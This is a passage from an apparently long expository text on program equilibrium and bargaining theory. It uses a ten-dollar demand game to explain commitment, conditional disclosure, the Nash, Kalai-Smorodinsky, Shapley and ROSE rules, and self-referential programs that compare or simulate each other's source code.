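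A partial commitment lets a side protect itself early and decide the rest later. Alice might commit only to never accepting less than four dollars. Bob can then no longer gain by pushing her down to one, but she can still choose any demand of four dollars or more once she knows more. If Bob sets the same minimum, each side can still end up with anything from four to six dollars. If both set a minimum of six, they can no longer reach a deal. A side can also commit indirectly, by handing its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory.

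A player who reads the other side's program may face a higher demand as a result. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that both sides trust, and Bob can read it before he commits. If he looks, he can avoid a clash by asking for exactly what her program leaves. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that Alice has a reason to demand more from an opponent who looked, because he probably looked in order to adapt. She can write this into her program, or she can watch the server and lock in a high demand after he visits it.

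The table shows what Bob gets in each case.

| Alice's program | Bob looks, then asks for what is left | Bob commits to five without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| Equal-split | 5 | 5 |
| Demands nine if Bob looked, otherwise five | 1 | 5 |

Let g be the probability that Alice's program is greedy and c the probability that its demand depends on whether Bob looked. Looking gains Bob a dollar if the program is greedy and costs him four if its demand depends on whether he looked, so he does better without looking whenever 4c is greater than g. If he estimates both probabilities at 20%, he gets $3.40 on average by looking and $4 by committing without looking. If he estimates g at 40% and c at 5%, he gets $3.20 on average by looking and $3 by committing without looking.

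Bob could instead commit, without looking at Alice's program, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands would total more than ten dollars. He would then have the same problem, because Alice's program can demand more from programs that do this.

A side that isn't ready to commit can protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other side's commitment. Say Alice has a program that would stand up to greedy opponents, but she can't prove until Friday that she will run it. If Bob commits on Wednesday to asking for nine dollars and she finds out, her best reply is to ask for one. If he knows that she can't find out, and expects her to ask for five, he does better to ask for five too. So Alice closes her channel until Friday and makes sure Bob can verify that it's closed. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob might do the same, and then their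 demands can still clash.

### Revealing private facts only to a safe reader

Inspecting a program can expose more than its strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first proposes a division without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country won't risk a sneak attack without knowing this, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war.

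A similar problem can arise with ten dollars. Alice proposes a split in whole dollars, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Bob has an outside offer of $5.50. He would accept six dollars either way, which would leave her four. If she proposes one dollar for him, she gets nine whenever he has no outside offer, or $6.75 on average, so she proposes one. If he does have the outside offer, he refuses and she gets nothing. Both would gain if he could prove he had the offer, because she would then propose six. But if the proof reveals who made the offer, she might take that deal for herself, so he stays silent.

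DiGiovanni and Clifton let a program read the other program before it decides whether to disclose anything. Bob's program would reveal the outside offer only to a program that gives him six dollars and leaves the offer alone. They prove that conditional disclosure can support any achievable outcome in which each player, whatever its private facts, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets. These outcomes include every efficient one. Unconditional disclosure is not enough in the war example.

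The programs still have to read each other without revealing the secrets. They could store the private facts separately from the code that governs strategy, and show only that code. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest a secure box in which each AI places a copy of itself. The copies read each other completely, but report back only the moves and disclosures that their programs produce. If a copy tries to send anything that the other side's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The box replaces a mediator, but both sides need some way to verify that it works as promised. Neural networks are harder to check because their commitments may be implicit in a very large number of parameters. Two networks trained independently may be unable to verify each other's commitments unless their developers have coordinated beforehand.

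## Choosing the share to ask for

Alice can learn which program she faces by verifying Bob's code, but not how much her own program should ask for. Every exact split of the ten dollars is stable once both sides settle on it. She therefore needs a rule that picks one split, preferably one that Bob would arrive at too.

### Two sides in the same position

Suppose Alice and Bob both care only about their average winnings, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Their positions are then identical, so any argument for giving Alice six dollars is equally an argument for giving Bob six, and they can't both get six out of ten. A rule that depends only on the payoffs and leaves no money unclaimed must give them five each.

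The argument fails if their positions differ. Alice might have a fallback worth two dollars while Bob has none, or Bob might be more afraid than she is of ending up with nothing. Economists have proposed several rules for such cases, and they sometimes give different splits.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) used utility to measure what each side gets. Utility is a number that captures preferences over gambles as well as over certain outcomes. If one outcome has utility 4 for Bob and another has utility 8, he is indifferent between getting the first for certain and flipping a coin between the second and an outcome with utility 0. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the number of dollars can be the utility.

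Nash's solution is the only rule with four properties, which Kıbrıs (2008) sets out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*:

- Efficiency: the rule always chooses an efficient agreement.
- Symmetry: if the two positions are the same, so are the two payoffs.
- Scale invariance: measuring one side's utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the agreement.
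- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable, but not the one the rule had chosen, the rule still chooses it.

Among the agreements that leave neither side worse off than disagreement, the rule picks the one that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u_A and u_B are Alice's and Bob's utilities from the agreement, and d_A and d_B are their utilities from disagreement. When their positions are equal, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, a six-four split gives 6 × 4 = 24, and a nine-one split gives 9 × 1 = 9, so the rule gives each of them five dollars.

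Suppose Alice gets two dollars if talks fail and Bob still gets nothing. If she receives x dollars, the product of their gains is (x − 2)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 6. In effect, she keeps her two dollars and they split the other eight evenly. Each extra dollar she would get if talks fail adds fifty cents to her share.

In another case neither side has a fallback, but Bob values money by its square root while Alice still cares only about average winnings. Bob is indifferent between $2.50 for certain and a coin flip for all ten dollars, because the square root of 2.5 is half the square root of 10. If he gets y dollars, the product of their utilities is (10 − y)√y. This is largest at y = 10/3, so Bob gets about $3.33 and Alice about $6.67.

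Bob gets less because he minds the risk of a breakdown more. Suppose Alice is holding out for six dollars and Bob for five. Alice would accept up to about a 17% chance of getting nothing rather than settle for five. Bob would accept only about an 11% chance rather than settle for four, so he has more reason to give way. Frederik Zeuthen analysed bargaining this way in 1930, and John Harsanyi later showed that the reasoning leads to Nash's solution.

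The square-root case also shows why Nash's rule is the only one with all four properties. By scale invariance, we can rescale both utilities so that Nash's split is worth exactly 1 to each side. No split of the money, or lottery between splits, then has a total utility above 2. Suppose a larger problem offers every pair of nonnegative payoffs with a total of 2 or less. That problem is symmetric, so a rule with symmetry and efficiency must choose 1 each. Alice and Bob's real options are part of this larger set and include 1 each, so by contraction independence the rule must choose 1 each for them too.

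### What each side could have hoped for

Critics of Nash's rule mostly object to contraction independence. Suppose both sides care only about average winnings, but a law forbids Bob from taking more than five dollars. Nash's rule still gives them five each, because the law allows an even split. Bob then gets the most he could, while Alice gets half of the most she could.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced this property with another. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Under the law, Alice could get at most ten dollars and Bob at most five, so she gets twice as much as he does, about $6.67 to $3.33.

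Under the replacement property, individual monotonicity, new agreements that don't change the most Alice could get can't leave Bob worse off. Nash's rule lacks this property. In a different game, either side could take ten dollars and leave the other nothing, or both could take $7.50, with lotteries allowed. Both rules choose $7.50 each. If a new deal then becomes available that pays Alice ten dollars and Bob seven, Nash's rule chooses it, so Bob gets fifty cents less than before. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses a lottery that pays each side about $7.69 on average.

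In the original ten-dollar game, the two rules agree when Alice has a two-dollar fallback. Each side could gain at most eight dollars over disagreement, so each gains four and Alice ends up with six. The rules differ when Bob values money by its square root. If Bob gets y dollars, Alice gets a fraction (10 − y)/10 of her best possible utility, and Bob gets √(y/10) of his. These fractions are equal, at about 62%, when y is about 3.82. Bob gets more than under Nash's rule but still less than half the money.

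### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for players who measure their payoffs in money and can pay each other. If the players joined a group one at a time, each could take the amount it adds to the group's total. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all the orders in which the players could join.

If Alice has the two-dollar fallback and joins first, she adds two dollars. If she joins second, the total rises from zero to ten, so she adds ten. Her average is six. Bob adds eight dollars if he joins second and nothing if he joins first, so his average is four. For two players the formula is

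Alice's share = (10 + d_A − d_B) / 2

with both fallbacks in dollars. Nash's rule gives the same result when both sides care only about average winnings. The Shapley value ignores attitudes to risk, so an author who applied it to the money in the square-root case would give Bob five dollars.

### Utilities have no common scale

The split that gives both sides equal utility depends on how each side's utility is scaled, and utility has no natural unit. If Bob multiplies all his utilities by 100, they still describe the same preferences, because he would make the same choices. Suppose Bob gets y dollars, his utility is √y, and Alice's is 10 − y. Their utilities are then equal when he gets $7.30. Multiplying his utility by √10, so that both scales run from zero to ten, lowers that amount to $3.82, and multiplying it by 100 instead lowers it to about one cent.

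"Equal" therefore has no meaning without a rule for what to compare. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares the fraction of its best possible gain that each side gets. Nash's rule picks the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. Changing a unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so the same agreement still has the largest product. The Shapley value treats the dollar as the common unit. Without such a rule, a rich bargainer and a poor one can both ask for eight dollars in the name of equality, he because each dollar means little to him and she because she needs the money more.

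### Preferences nobody can check

If the rule for splitting the money depends on the authors' preferences, they have a reason to misreport them. Suppose each program reports how its author values money, and Nash's rule divides the ten dollars using those reports. The table shows Bob's share and follows an example in Kıbrıs about tariff negotiations.

| | Alice declares dollars | Alice declares square root |
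|---|---|---|
| **Bob declares dollars** | 5.00 | 6.67 |
| **Bob declares square root** | 3.33 | 5.00 |

Whatever Alice declares, Bob gets $1.67 more by declaring that he cares only about average winnings, whether or not that is true. Alice has the same incentive, so both make this declaration and get five dollars each. Kıbrıs reports a general result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian (1979). If players can claim to be cautious about risk but not to enjoy it, each does best under Nash's rule by claiming as little caution as possible, and they divide a single good equally.

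Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied misreporting when there are several goods to divide, under a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Sobel showed that an equilibrium of the misreporting game can produce the same division the players would reach if they started with equal purchasing power and traded at market prices according to their true preferences.

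Reading source code does little to expose such lies. The code shows how a program uses the preferences it declares, but not whether its author really holds them. Lying about preferences hardly matters with only ten dollars at stake. Nash thought money was a satisfactory measure of utility in many cases, and this is surely one of them. Lying about fallbacks matters more, because each dollar of fallback that Alice falsely claims gains her fifty cents if Bob believes her. But Bob may be able to check her claim, if the contest's rules guarantee the fallback or Alice can prove she has it.

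### Threats and the ROSE value

Under rules that start from the disagreement payoff, a player can also gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose neither side has a fallback, but Bob acquires a device that would cost Alice four dollars if talks failed, at no cost to him. Her disagreement payoff falls to minus four. Even if Bob never uses the device, Nash's rule and the Shapley value then give Alice three dollars instead of five, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her about $4.17.

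In September 2022 the forum writer Diffractor proposed a rule meant to resist such threats, called ROSE, for "random-order surplus extraction", in a post listed on LessWrong's *Fairness* page. One side, chosen at random, gets the initiative and takes as much as it can while leaving the other just enough to agree. The ROSE value is the average of the two possible outcomes.

In the ten-dollar game, Alice takes everything if she has the initiative and gets nothing if Bob has it, so her average is five dollars. Bob's device doesn't change this, because he can already leave her with nothing and can't take more than the ten dollars, assuming the game gives him no claim on her other money. If Alice has a two-dollar fallback, Bob has to leave her two dollars when he has the initiative, so her average is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 dollars.

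When dollars don't measure both sides' utilities, the ROSE rule needs an exchange rate between the utilities. It uses the rate at which a small change in the chosen split trades one side's utility for the other's. Measured at that rate, both sides fall short of the best outcome they could have hoped for by the same amount. Nash's rule uses the same kind of rate, but makes both sides gain the same amount over disagreement. A worse disagreement outcome therefore changes Nash's split directly, but it changes the ROSE split only if it changes the best outcome one side could hope for. With Bob's square-root utility, the ROSE rule gives him about $4.44.

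The protection is incomplete. If Bob can destroy Alice's two-dollar fallback, her ROSE share drops from six dollars to five. He can also profit from a threat that hurts her only if she responds in a way he dislikes, though his profit is limited by what he stands to gain, however badly the threat would hurt her. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE splits, so the two sides must still agree on one. Diffractor's proof that no other rule meets the chosen requirements covers only a special case, in which one player can do nothing except pay the other.

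### Why an obvious split may win

People often settle on a split without deriving it from anything. Schelling called an option a focal point if each side expects the other to choose it because it stands out. If Alice expects Bob to ask for five dollars, she should ask for five too, whatever her reason for expecting it. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* suggests that an equal split may stand out especially when people divide a fixed amount.

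Experiments mostly support this. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* reports that equal money earnings are consistently a powerful focal point. It also reports that in almost all the earlier experiments the equal outcome also had the highest total, so those experiments couldn't separate a preference for equality from a preference for efficiency.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, had pairs of players negotiate before a deadline by claiming valuable objects laid out in space. Even when the layout suggested an unequal or inefficient division, the players tended strongly to agree on efficient divisions with as little inequality as possible.

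Cues unrelated to payoffs help players coordinate less when their interests conflict. Isoni (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, tested players who could not communicate. Players who knew only their own payoffs let that knowledge influence their choices, although it couldn't help them coordinate. Cues helped more when players had no exact payoff information, but still less than when there was no conflict.

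For program authors, this favours an equal split over one that depends on private preferences or incidental details, such as whose name comes first in the file. Any author is likely to think of five dollars. An author who asks for $3.82 has to hope that the other author knows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, has chosen it, and shares their beliefs about how Bob values money.

### Choosing a rule without knowing the other author's

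The table compares the dollar shares that the rules give in four situations. Each share belongs to the side named at the top of its column, except where the positions are equal.

| Rule | Equal positions | Side with a $2 fallback | Side with square-root utility | Side facing a $4 loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nash | 5 | 6 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 | 6 | 3.82 | 4.17 |
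| Shapley, applied to money | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| ROSE | 5 | 6 | 4.44 | 5 |

The four formal rules agree on six dollars for the side with a fallback, if both sides can verify it. But the other author may believe the money should be split equally. Suppose Alice has a two-dollar fallback and thinks Bob will ask for four dollars with probability p, and otherwise for five. If she asks for six, she gets six when he asks for four and her fallback when he asks for five. If she asks for five, she gets five either way. Asking for six is therefore better only if p is above three quarters.

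Bob has no fallback, so he gets nothing if the two requests total more than ten dollars. If Alice asks for either five or six, he is certain to get four dollars by asking for four. He should ask for five only if he is more than 80% sure that she will ask for five. Two careful authors can therefore ask for five and four, leaving a dollar unclaimed.

The square-root case is more dangerous because the formal rules give different splits. If Alice follows Nash's rule and Bob follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's, she asks for $6.67 and he asks for $3.82. The total is 49 cents too much, so both get nothing. If they swap rules, they leave 49 cents unclaimed. Even authors who use the same rule can ask for a cent too much in total if both round up, so a program should round its demand down.

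Nash's rule has the most support from models of how people bargain. Nash showed in 1953 that if players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, the equilibria of the demand game approach his split as the uncertainty shrinks. Kıbrıs also describes a game in which players take turns making offers, and its outcome approaches the same split as the players become more patient.

Eric van Damme (1986) studied a game, also described by Kıbrıs, in which each side names a rule for dividing the money. If the rules conflict, neither side may receive more than its own rule gave it, and the players apply both rules again to the agreements that remain. In the square-root case, suppose Alice names Nash's rule and Bob names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. After the first round, Nash's rule still gives Bob $3.33, because that split remains available. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives him only $3.56,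 because the caps have cut his best possible utility by a larger fraction than Alice's. The next round lowers this to $3.44, and further rounds bring it towards $3.33. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name Nash's.

This result doesn't settle the matter for the ten-dollar game, where incompatible demands pay nothing and there is no second round. The solution can also depend on whether players can revise their claims. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) designed a bargaining procedure that leads to Nash's solution when they can't, and to Kalai and Smorodinsky's when they can revise all of them. One-shot demands are closer to the version without revisions, which modestly favours Nash's rule.

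For a ten-dollar contest with no fallbacks, asking for five is the strongest choice, because every rule in the table gives five unless someone can make threats. Where one side has a fallback that both authors can verify, there is a good case for sharing only the gain over disagreement, but some opponents will probably ask for half the total. If players can build devices like Bob's, equal money and the ROSE value both give five dollars, and neither rewards the player who built the device. Programs that can read each other's code don't have to guess the other author's rule, though Stuart Armstrong's impossibility result limits what they can achieve when their rules differ.

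## Checking the other program by comparing its text with your own

Once Alice has settled on a share, she can make her program's demand depend on what Bob has submitted. The simplest way is to compare the two texts. McAfee and Howard built their cooperating programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma this way, and the idea carries over to ten dollars:

```
def copy_comparing(other):
    if other == my_source:
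        return 5
    return 10
```

If both authors submit this program, the texts match, and each side demands five dollars and gets it. If Bob submits any other text, Alice's program demands all ten dollars, so the two demands fit within the ten only if Bob's is zero. Either way he gets nothing, instead of the five dollars he could have had. The same is true for Alice, so two copies of the program are a program equilibrium.

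Two equal-split programs are also in equilibrium, but an author who faces one can switch to the yielding program without losing money. Against the copy-comparing program, any change, even a harmless one, costs the author five dollars.

| Opponent | Copy-comparing program gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 5 | 5 |
| Equal-split | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Yielding | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent is an exact copy of the copy-comparing program with probability c, an equal-split program with probability e, a yielding program with probability y, and otherwise a greedy program. The copy-comparing program averages 5c + 10y dollars, and the equal-split program averages 5e + 5y. Comparing texts therefore earns more on average only when c + y is greater than e.

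### How a program can contain its own text

The comparison needs `my_source`, the program's own text. Some contests supply it. Tennenholtz's programming language, for example, has a keyword that stands for the text of the program using it. Without such help, the program has to produce its own text. It can't simply store the whole text as a string, because it would then have to be longer than itself.

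The solution is to store only part of the text and use that part twice. Howard first shows this with English instructions for checking that a proposed text begins with a certain passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. The passage is the instructions themselves, so a text made of the instructions followed by a quoted copy of them passes its own test. Howard's BASIC version has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store those instructions as data, and a closing line.

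Python needs only three lines:

```
s = 's = %r\ndef demand(other):\n    return 5 if other == s %% s else 10\n'
def demand(other):
    return 5 if other == s % s else 10
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked `%r`. The expression `s % s` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the complete text of the program. Kleene's recursion theorem, from mathematical logic, guarantees that any general-purpose programming language can express a program that constructs its own text.

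### Tennenholtz's theorem

Tennenholtz proved that the same construction works in every game. A set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, which means that the players can produce it by each choosing a strategy and randomising independently.
- It gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it.

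To show that any such payoffs are possible, Tennenholtz has all the players submit the same file. The file lists each player's part in producing the agreed payoffs and, for each player, what the others should do to hold that player to its threat point. When the file runs, it compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it looks up the number of the player who submitted it and plays that player's part. If one player's text differs, it plays the punishment for that player, who gets at most the threat point and so gains nothing by deviating.

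With two players, the converse holds because either player can submit a program that always plays that player's safest strategy, randomising if necessary. This guarantees the player at least the threat point, so no equilibrium can give that player less.

Similar theorems hold for repeated games, in which players punish a cheat in later rounds. This game has only one round, but before moving, a program can detect that the other program's text differs from its own.

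Independent randomising can restrict the payoffs that players can reach. In the Scheduling Game, the two people would average 2 each if a shared coin chose between slot 1 and slot 2. If their assistants flip separate coins, they name different slots half the time and average 1 each. Cooper and colleagues also study a version in which the programs can read the same random sequence, which would serve as the shared coin. The restriction doesn't matter when splitting ten dollars, because the players can reach any pair of payoffs that adds up to ten or less by demanding those amounts.

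### The same file can hold nine and one

In the demand game the threat point is zero and the punishment is a demand for ten. The shared file can therefore be very short:

```
shares = {1: 9, 2: 1}

def agreed_split(other, my_number):
    if other == my_source:
        return shares[my_number]
    return 10
```

Say Alice is player 1 and Bob is player 2. If both submit this file, she gets nine dollars and he gets one. If he submits anything else, he gets nothing, so he has no reason to change. This is an equilibrium for the same reason that an even split is, although Bob now loses only one dollar by submitting a different file.

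Text comparison can also stabilize a split that wastes money, such as four and four, which isn't stable in the ordinary demand game. Here, a player who wants to ask for six has to submit a different text, and the other program then demands ten. Every exact split was already stable when programs couldn't read each other's code, so text comparison adds only wasteful outcomes to this game.

These additions disappear if the programs can't detect changes. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can change what their program does without changing what the other program sees. If both players can do this, program equilibria can produce only the outcomes of ordinary equilibria in which nobody randomises. Cooperation is then no longer possible in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ten-dollar game, four and four is ruled out too, but every exact split is still possible.

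Comparing texts thus enforces whatever numbers the authors put in `shares`, but doesn't help them choose those numbers. Whoever writes the file can also gain an advantage. If Alice publishes the nine-one version and Bob is sure she will submit it, his best option is to submit it too and get one dollar.

### Freaky Fairness

Vladimir Slepnev, the forum writer cousin_it, tried in 2009 to have the program work out the split as well. His algorithm, Freaky Fairness, is meant for any number of players who can pay each other after the game. Each copy goes through four steps:

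1. It computes the security value of every group of players, which is the most that the group's members can guarantee themselves in total by acting together.
2. It compares every other player's text with its own and sorts the players into copies and others.
3. If everyone is a copy, it calculates each player's Shapley value, the average amount the player adds over all orders of joining the group. It plays its part in the outcome with the highest total, and then makes whatever payments are needed to give everyone their Shapley value.
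4. If anyone is not a copy, it plays its part in holding the non-copies, taken as one group, to their security value.

Alice and Bob can guarantee themselves ten dollars together but nothing alone, so each has a Shapley value of five dollars. If their programs are copies of each other, they might reach this split by having Alice demand ten dollars and Bob zero, after which Alice pays Bob five. Many outcomes total ten dollars, but both programs pick the same one because they run the same code. If the text of Bob's program is not a copy of hers, Alice's program demands all ten dollars, so Bob can't get anything.

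In this game, Freaky Fairness does the same job as the copy-comparing program, but it is more useful when the game can vary. If Alice could guarantee herself two dollars, the same text would give her six and Bob four, so the programmers don't need a new file for each game. They still have to choose the rule, because a version that gave player 1 everything above player 2's security value would also be an equilibrium.

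Slepnev argued that Freaky Fairness is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither a single player nor a group acting together can gain by abandoning it. The forum user benelliott refuted this in *Freaky unfairness* (2011) with a three-player game. Each player nominates one player, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. One player alone can't guarantee any money, but any two can guarantee $300 by both nominating the same one of them, so the Shapley values are $100 each. If two players abandon Freaky Fairness together, they can take the whole prize and get $150 each, whatever the third does.

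Slepnev's proof assumed that the Shapley division gives every group at least its security value, but in this game each pair gets $200 and could secure $300. No other division would fix this. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' totals always add up to $600, and satisfying all three would take $900. Hanson's puzzle about agents who divide a pie by majority vote has the same problem.

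Slepnev accepted the correction. His claim can hold only in games where some division gives every group its security value, and even in those games it may need a different rule from Shapley's. In the discussion under *Freaky unfairness*, benelliott added that the other games have no strong equilibrium, because some group always gets less than it could secure. Freaky Fairness is still an ordinary equilibrium in the nomination game, since the two remaining copies can deny a single deviator any of the prize.

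The objection doesn't apply to two players. The Shapley value gives each player what they can guarantee alone (their security value) plus half of what the two gain by acting together. That gain is never negative, because two players acting together can still each play their safest strategy. So neither gets less than their security value. The pair already receives the highest possible total, so no joint change can make both better off. In a comment on his draft *loebian cooperation version 2*, Slepnev wrote that he believed the result still held for two players.

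### Two programs that differ by a space

Suppose Alice and Bob independently decide to write a program that demands five dollars from an exact copy of itself and ten from any other program. Alice types `other == my_source` and Bob types `other==my_source`. Because the spacing differs, neither program recognizes the other as a copy, so both demand ten dollars and Alice and Bob get nothing.

Howard noticed in 1988 that adding spaces to a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself creates new types, each of which cooperates with its own type but not with the others. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an added comment is enough to prevent cooperation, and so is writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call such a program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in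 the Prisoner's Dilemma* and compare a population of them to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

Alice could have her program ignore spaces and comments, but this works only if Bob's does too. Otherwise her program recognises his and demands five, while his rejects hers and demands ten.

It would be better to check whether the two programs do the same thing, even if their text differs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) consider this test in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, but note that no general procedure can decide it. Even a perfect test would not always help. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld imagines one programmer writing "if the texts are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Filan observes that these two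 programs do behave differently, because each cooperates with a different text.

Programs lose more from a failed match when splitting ten dollars than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Howard's version of the dilemma, each program scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so copy-comparing programs that fail to recognise each other do no worse than programs that always defect. In Howard's imagined tournament, where five programs of each kind all play one another once, each defector scores 9 and each copy-comparing program scores 13.

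If we run the same tournament with each pair splitting ten dollars, and replace the defectors with equal-split programs, every program ends up with $20. Ten equal-split programs would have earned $45 each. If the five copy-comparing programs differ in spacing, so that three share one text and two share another, the three earn only $10 each and the two only $5 each.

If a milder response to a mismatch deters deliberate mismatches and makes accidental ones harmless, then comparing the texts has no effect. Suppose the agreed shares are a dollars for Alice and 10 − a for Bob, and that their programs demand f_A and f_B when the texts differ. Bob could submit a different program and collect 10 − f_A, so f_A must be at least a to keep him from gaining. By the same reasoning, f_B must be at least 10 − a. But an accidental mismatch is harmless only if f_A + f_B is at most ten. The only numbers that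 meet all three conditions are f_A = a and f_B = 10 − a, so each program would demand its agreed share whether or not the texts matched.

Fixed demands are therefore the better choice for splitting a fixed sum exactly. They are just as stable as comparing texts, and a stray space in the code can't ruin them. Comparing texts is worth that risk in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the outcome both sides want would not be stable without it.

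### Agreeing on a text

Authors who compare texts can protect themselves by agreeing on one version of the file, comparing hashes to confirm that their copies are identical, and submitting it unchanged. The file should assign shares by player number, because inserting an author's name would make the copies different. They should also check that the contest's software doesn't alter the file, for instance by converting its line endings.

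This approach assumes that the programmers can talk before they submit, use the same programming language, and have already agreed how to split the money. Oesterheld tells Filan that programmers can sometimes just propose a program to each other, but that coordinating is very difficult when they write independently, perhaps at different times, and their programs do more than play this one game.

Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that a program uses for the game at hand, so that the rest of the code can differ. A decoy program could exploit this by containing the right subroutine without using it. Oesterheld recalls an early Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs searched each other for particular words, and thinks the winner contained the words and defected anyway. In the ten-dollar game, a decoy gains nothing as long as the agreed shares add up to the full ten dollars.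 If Alice's program demands five because it found the subroutine, Bob can't get more than five, whatever his program does.

A program can also store a list of acceptable texts and treat a match with any of them as a copy. Barasz and colleagues warn that an author should list only programs that would accept the author's own program in return. Two different programs can recognise each other this way. Howard notes that the self-reference trick extends to a pair of programs that each cooperate with the other, even if neither cooperates with a copy of itself. But an author can list only texts they already know about, so if Bob writes a program without telling anyone, it will still face a demand for all ten dollars, however fair his program is.

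## Checking the other program by running it or by proving what it will do

Alice wants to know what Bob's program will demand. Comparing its text with that of her own program tells her only if the two are identical. Her program can instead run Bob's program and see what it demands, or search for a mathematical proof of what it will demand. With either method, a stray space, a comment or a different programming language makes no difference.

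### Running the other program

The yielding program already runs its opponent, but two yielding programs keep running each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired this with a random draw. With a small probability ε, the program makes a fixed demand without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and answers the demand it sees. For ten dollars and ε = 0.05, Alice could write:

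```
def simulating(other):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return 5
    demand = run(other, my_source)
    return max(5, 10 - demand)
```

The last line asks for whatever the other program leaves, but never for less than five dollars.

Suppose Bob submits the same program. Alice's copy will probably run Bob's, which will probably run Alice's, and so on. But each copy has a 5% chance of demanding five without running another, so the chain ends with probability 1. The copy that ran the last one then demands five too, as does every copy before it, back to the first. Alice and Bob each get five dollars. The chain contains 1/ε = 20 copies on average, counting the first, and about one chain in 170 is longer than 100 copies.

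The greedy program, which always demands nine, earns nothing against the simulating program. The simulating program demands five whether or not it runs the greedy program first, so the demands total fourteen, more than the ten dollars available. The minimum of five provides this protection, not the random draw. If the last line were `return 10 - demand`, two copies would still get five dollars each, but the greedy program would collect its nine dollars 95% of the time, for an average of $8.55.

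No opponent can get more than five dollars against the simulating program, so two copies of it are a program equilibrium. The equal-split program also limits opponents to five dollars, but the simulating program can collect more than five itself when an opponent demands less. It averages $6.90 against a program that always demands three.

This can backfire when both programs can demand the leftover money. Suppose Alice lowers the two fives in her program to fours, while Bob keeps his at five. Their minimum demands leave one dollar over. Alice's program demands four or five, depending on which program ends its chain, and Bob's demands five or six. The two chains use separate random numbers, so in about 24% of plays Alice's program demands five, Bob's demands six, and both get nothing. Alice averages about $3.30 and Bob about $4.06. With fixed demands of four and five dollars, they would have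 received those amounts.

Oesterheld designed the program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where ε can't be too large because the blind move is to cooperate, and an opponent that always defects profits from it. If mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and defecting against a cooperator pays 4, a constant defector averages 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε. Cooperation is stable only if this is no more than 3, so ε can be at most 2/3. With ten dollars, any ε is safe because a blind demand for five gives the greedy program nothing. Setting ε to one half produces chains of two copies on average and loses only some of the leftovers, earning $6 instead of $6.90 against the program that always demands three.

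A larger ε also shortens the running time. Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, objects that two copies with a small ε call each other for a long time with no benefit. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without making all the calls.

The method also works for games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld shows how to turn strategies for a repeated two-player game into programs for a single play. The blind move corresponds to the strategy's first move, and each later answer to its reaction to the opponent's previous move. The program inherits properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it. But the strategy can react only to the opponent's most recent move, because the program sees only one demand.

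### Running it more than once

If Bob's program randomises, a single run can mislead Alice, so she might want her program to run his twice. If his program also runs hers twice, each run starts two more, and at ε = 0.05 the process finishes only one time in 19. The same thing happens in a three-player game when each program runs the other two.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program set the depth of its simulations before it runs any. Their method assumes that all the programs can read the same endless sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on versions of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front, so every simulated program gets a lower count and the process must end. The original program then responds to all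 the moves it has seen, like a player in the later rounds of a repeated game.

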